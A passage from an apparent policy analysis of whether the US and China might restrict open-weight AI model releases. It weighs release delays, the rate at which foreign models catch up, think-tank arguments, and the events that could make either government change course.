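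A release schedule would let defenders prepare for a known date. But the Manhattan Institute wants American models to win users from Chinese ones, which had 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. If the best Chinese open models are four to six months behind the frontier, an American model released after a year will already be worse than them. A shorter delay would leave less time for evaluation and cost developers more revenue. The institute admits that the range of models that are strong enough, safe enough and can be released without hurting their developers' business may be narrow.

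Opponents of any new restriction would leave release rates unchanged. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who gets it easily. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US penalties on open models would give other countries the lead in them. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* proposes prosecuting harmful conduct instead of regulating code. Prosecution could reduce opportunistic misuse by people who fear being caught, but it's unlikely to deter a foreign state agency.

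The case against a unilateral ban is strongest when foreign developers already publish models that are about as good. With a foreign rate of 1.5 a year, a domestic ban adds only two months to the average wait, and lawful users lose their domestic models. The case is weaker when one country's developers are well ahead in a dangerous skill. R Street argues that restricted access to Claude Mythos didn't contain its abilities for long, but Kimi K3 still trailed the best US models by a wide margin in the joint cyber tests of July. If the foreign rate for the most advanced skills were only 0.2 a year, a domestic ban would extend the average wait from about 7 months to 17.

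### What could make either government reverse

The US government supports open models partly because it doesn't want the world to depend on Chinese ones. If China stopped publishing its best models, that reason would be weaker, and an American ban would delay attackers by 16 months instead of two. But American developers could then win users who had relied on Chinese models. China's decision could therefore move American policy toward or away from a ban, depending on whether security officials or supporters of exports have more influence.

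A serious attack with an open model could also change American policy, even if a ban would achieve little. The response might well depend on where the model came from. Restricting the use of a Chinese model is politically easier than stopping Meta from publishing its models, but it does less to keep criminals from getting a model.

Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests are more likely than political dissent to lead China to restrict open-weight models, because the state already monitors the internet closely and the most capable models need expensive hardware. There is some evidence that the threat is growing. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

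China might also restrict open-weight releases if its developers moved ahead of American ones. Their weights would then give competitors something new, and both the companies and the government would have more to protect. China might relax its controls again if foreign customers moved to American open models, or if its developers fell behind because they could no longer build on each other's work.

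Chinese officials also disagree among themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the planning ministry has linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, while the national standards body is drafting rules for how developers release models. Policy might therefore change through a licensing office or a technical standard, without an announced ban.

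A government that restricts open-weight releases and lifts the restriction after a year has denied lawful users a year of access. If it instead allows releases for a year and then restricts them, it can stop the next model, but the models developers have already published will stay available.
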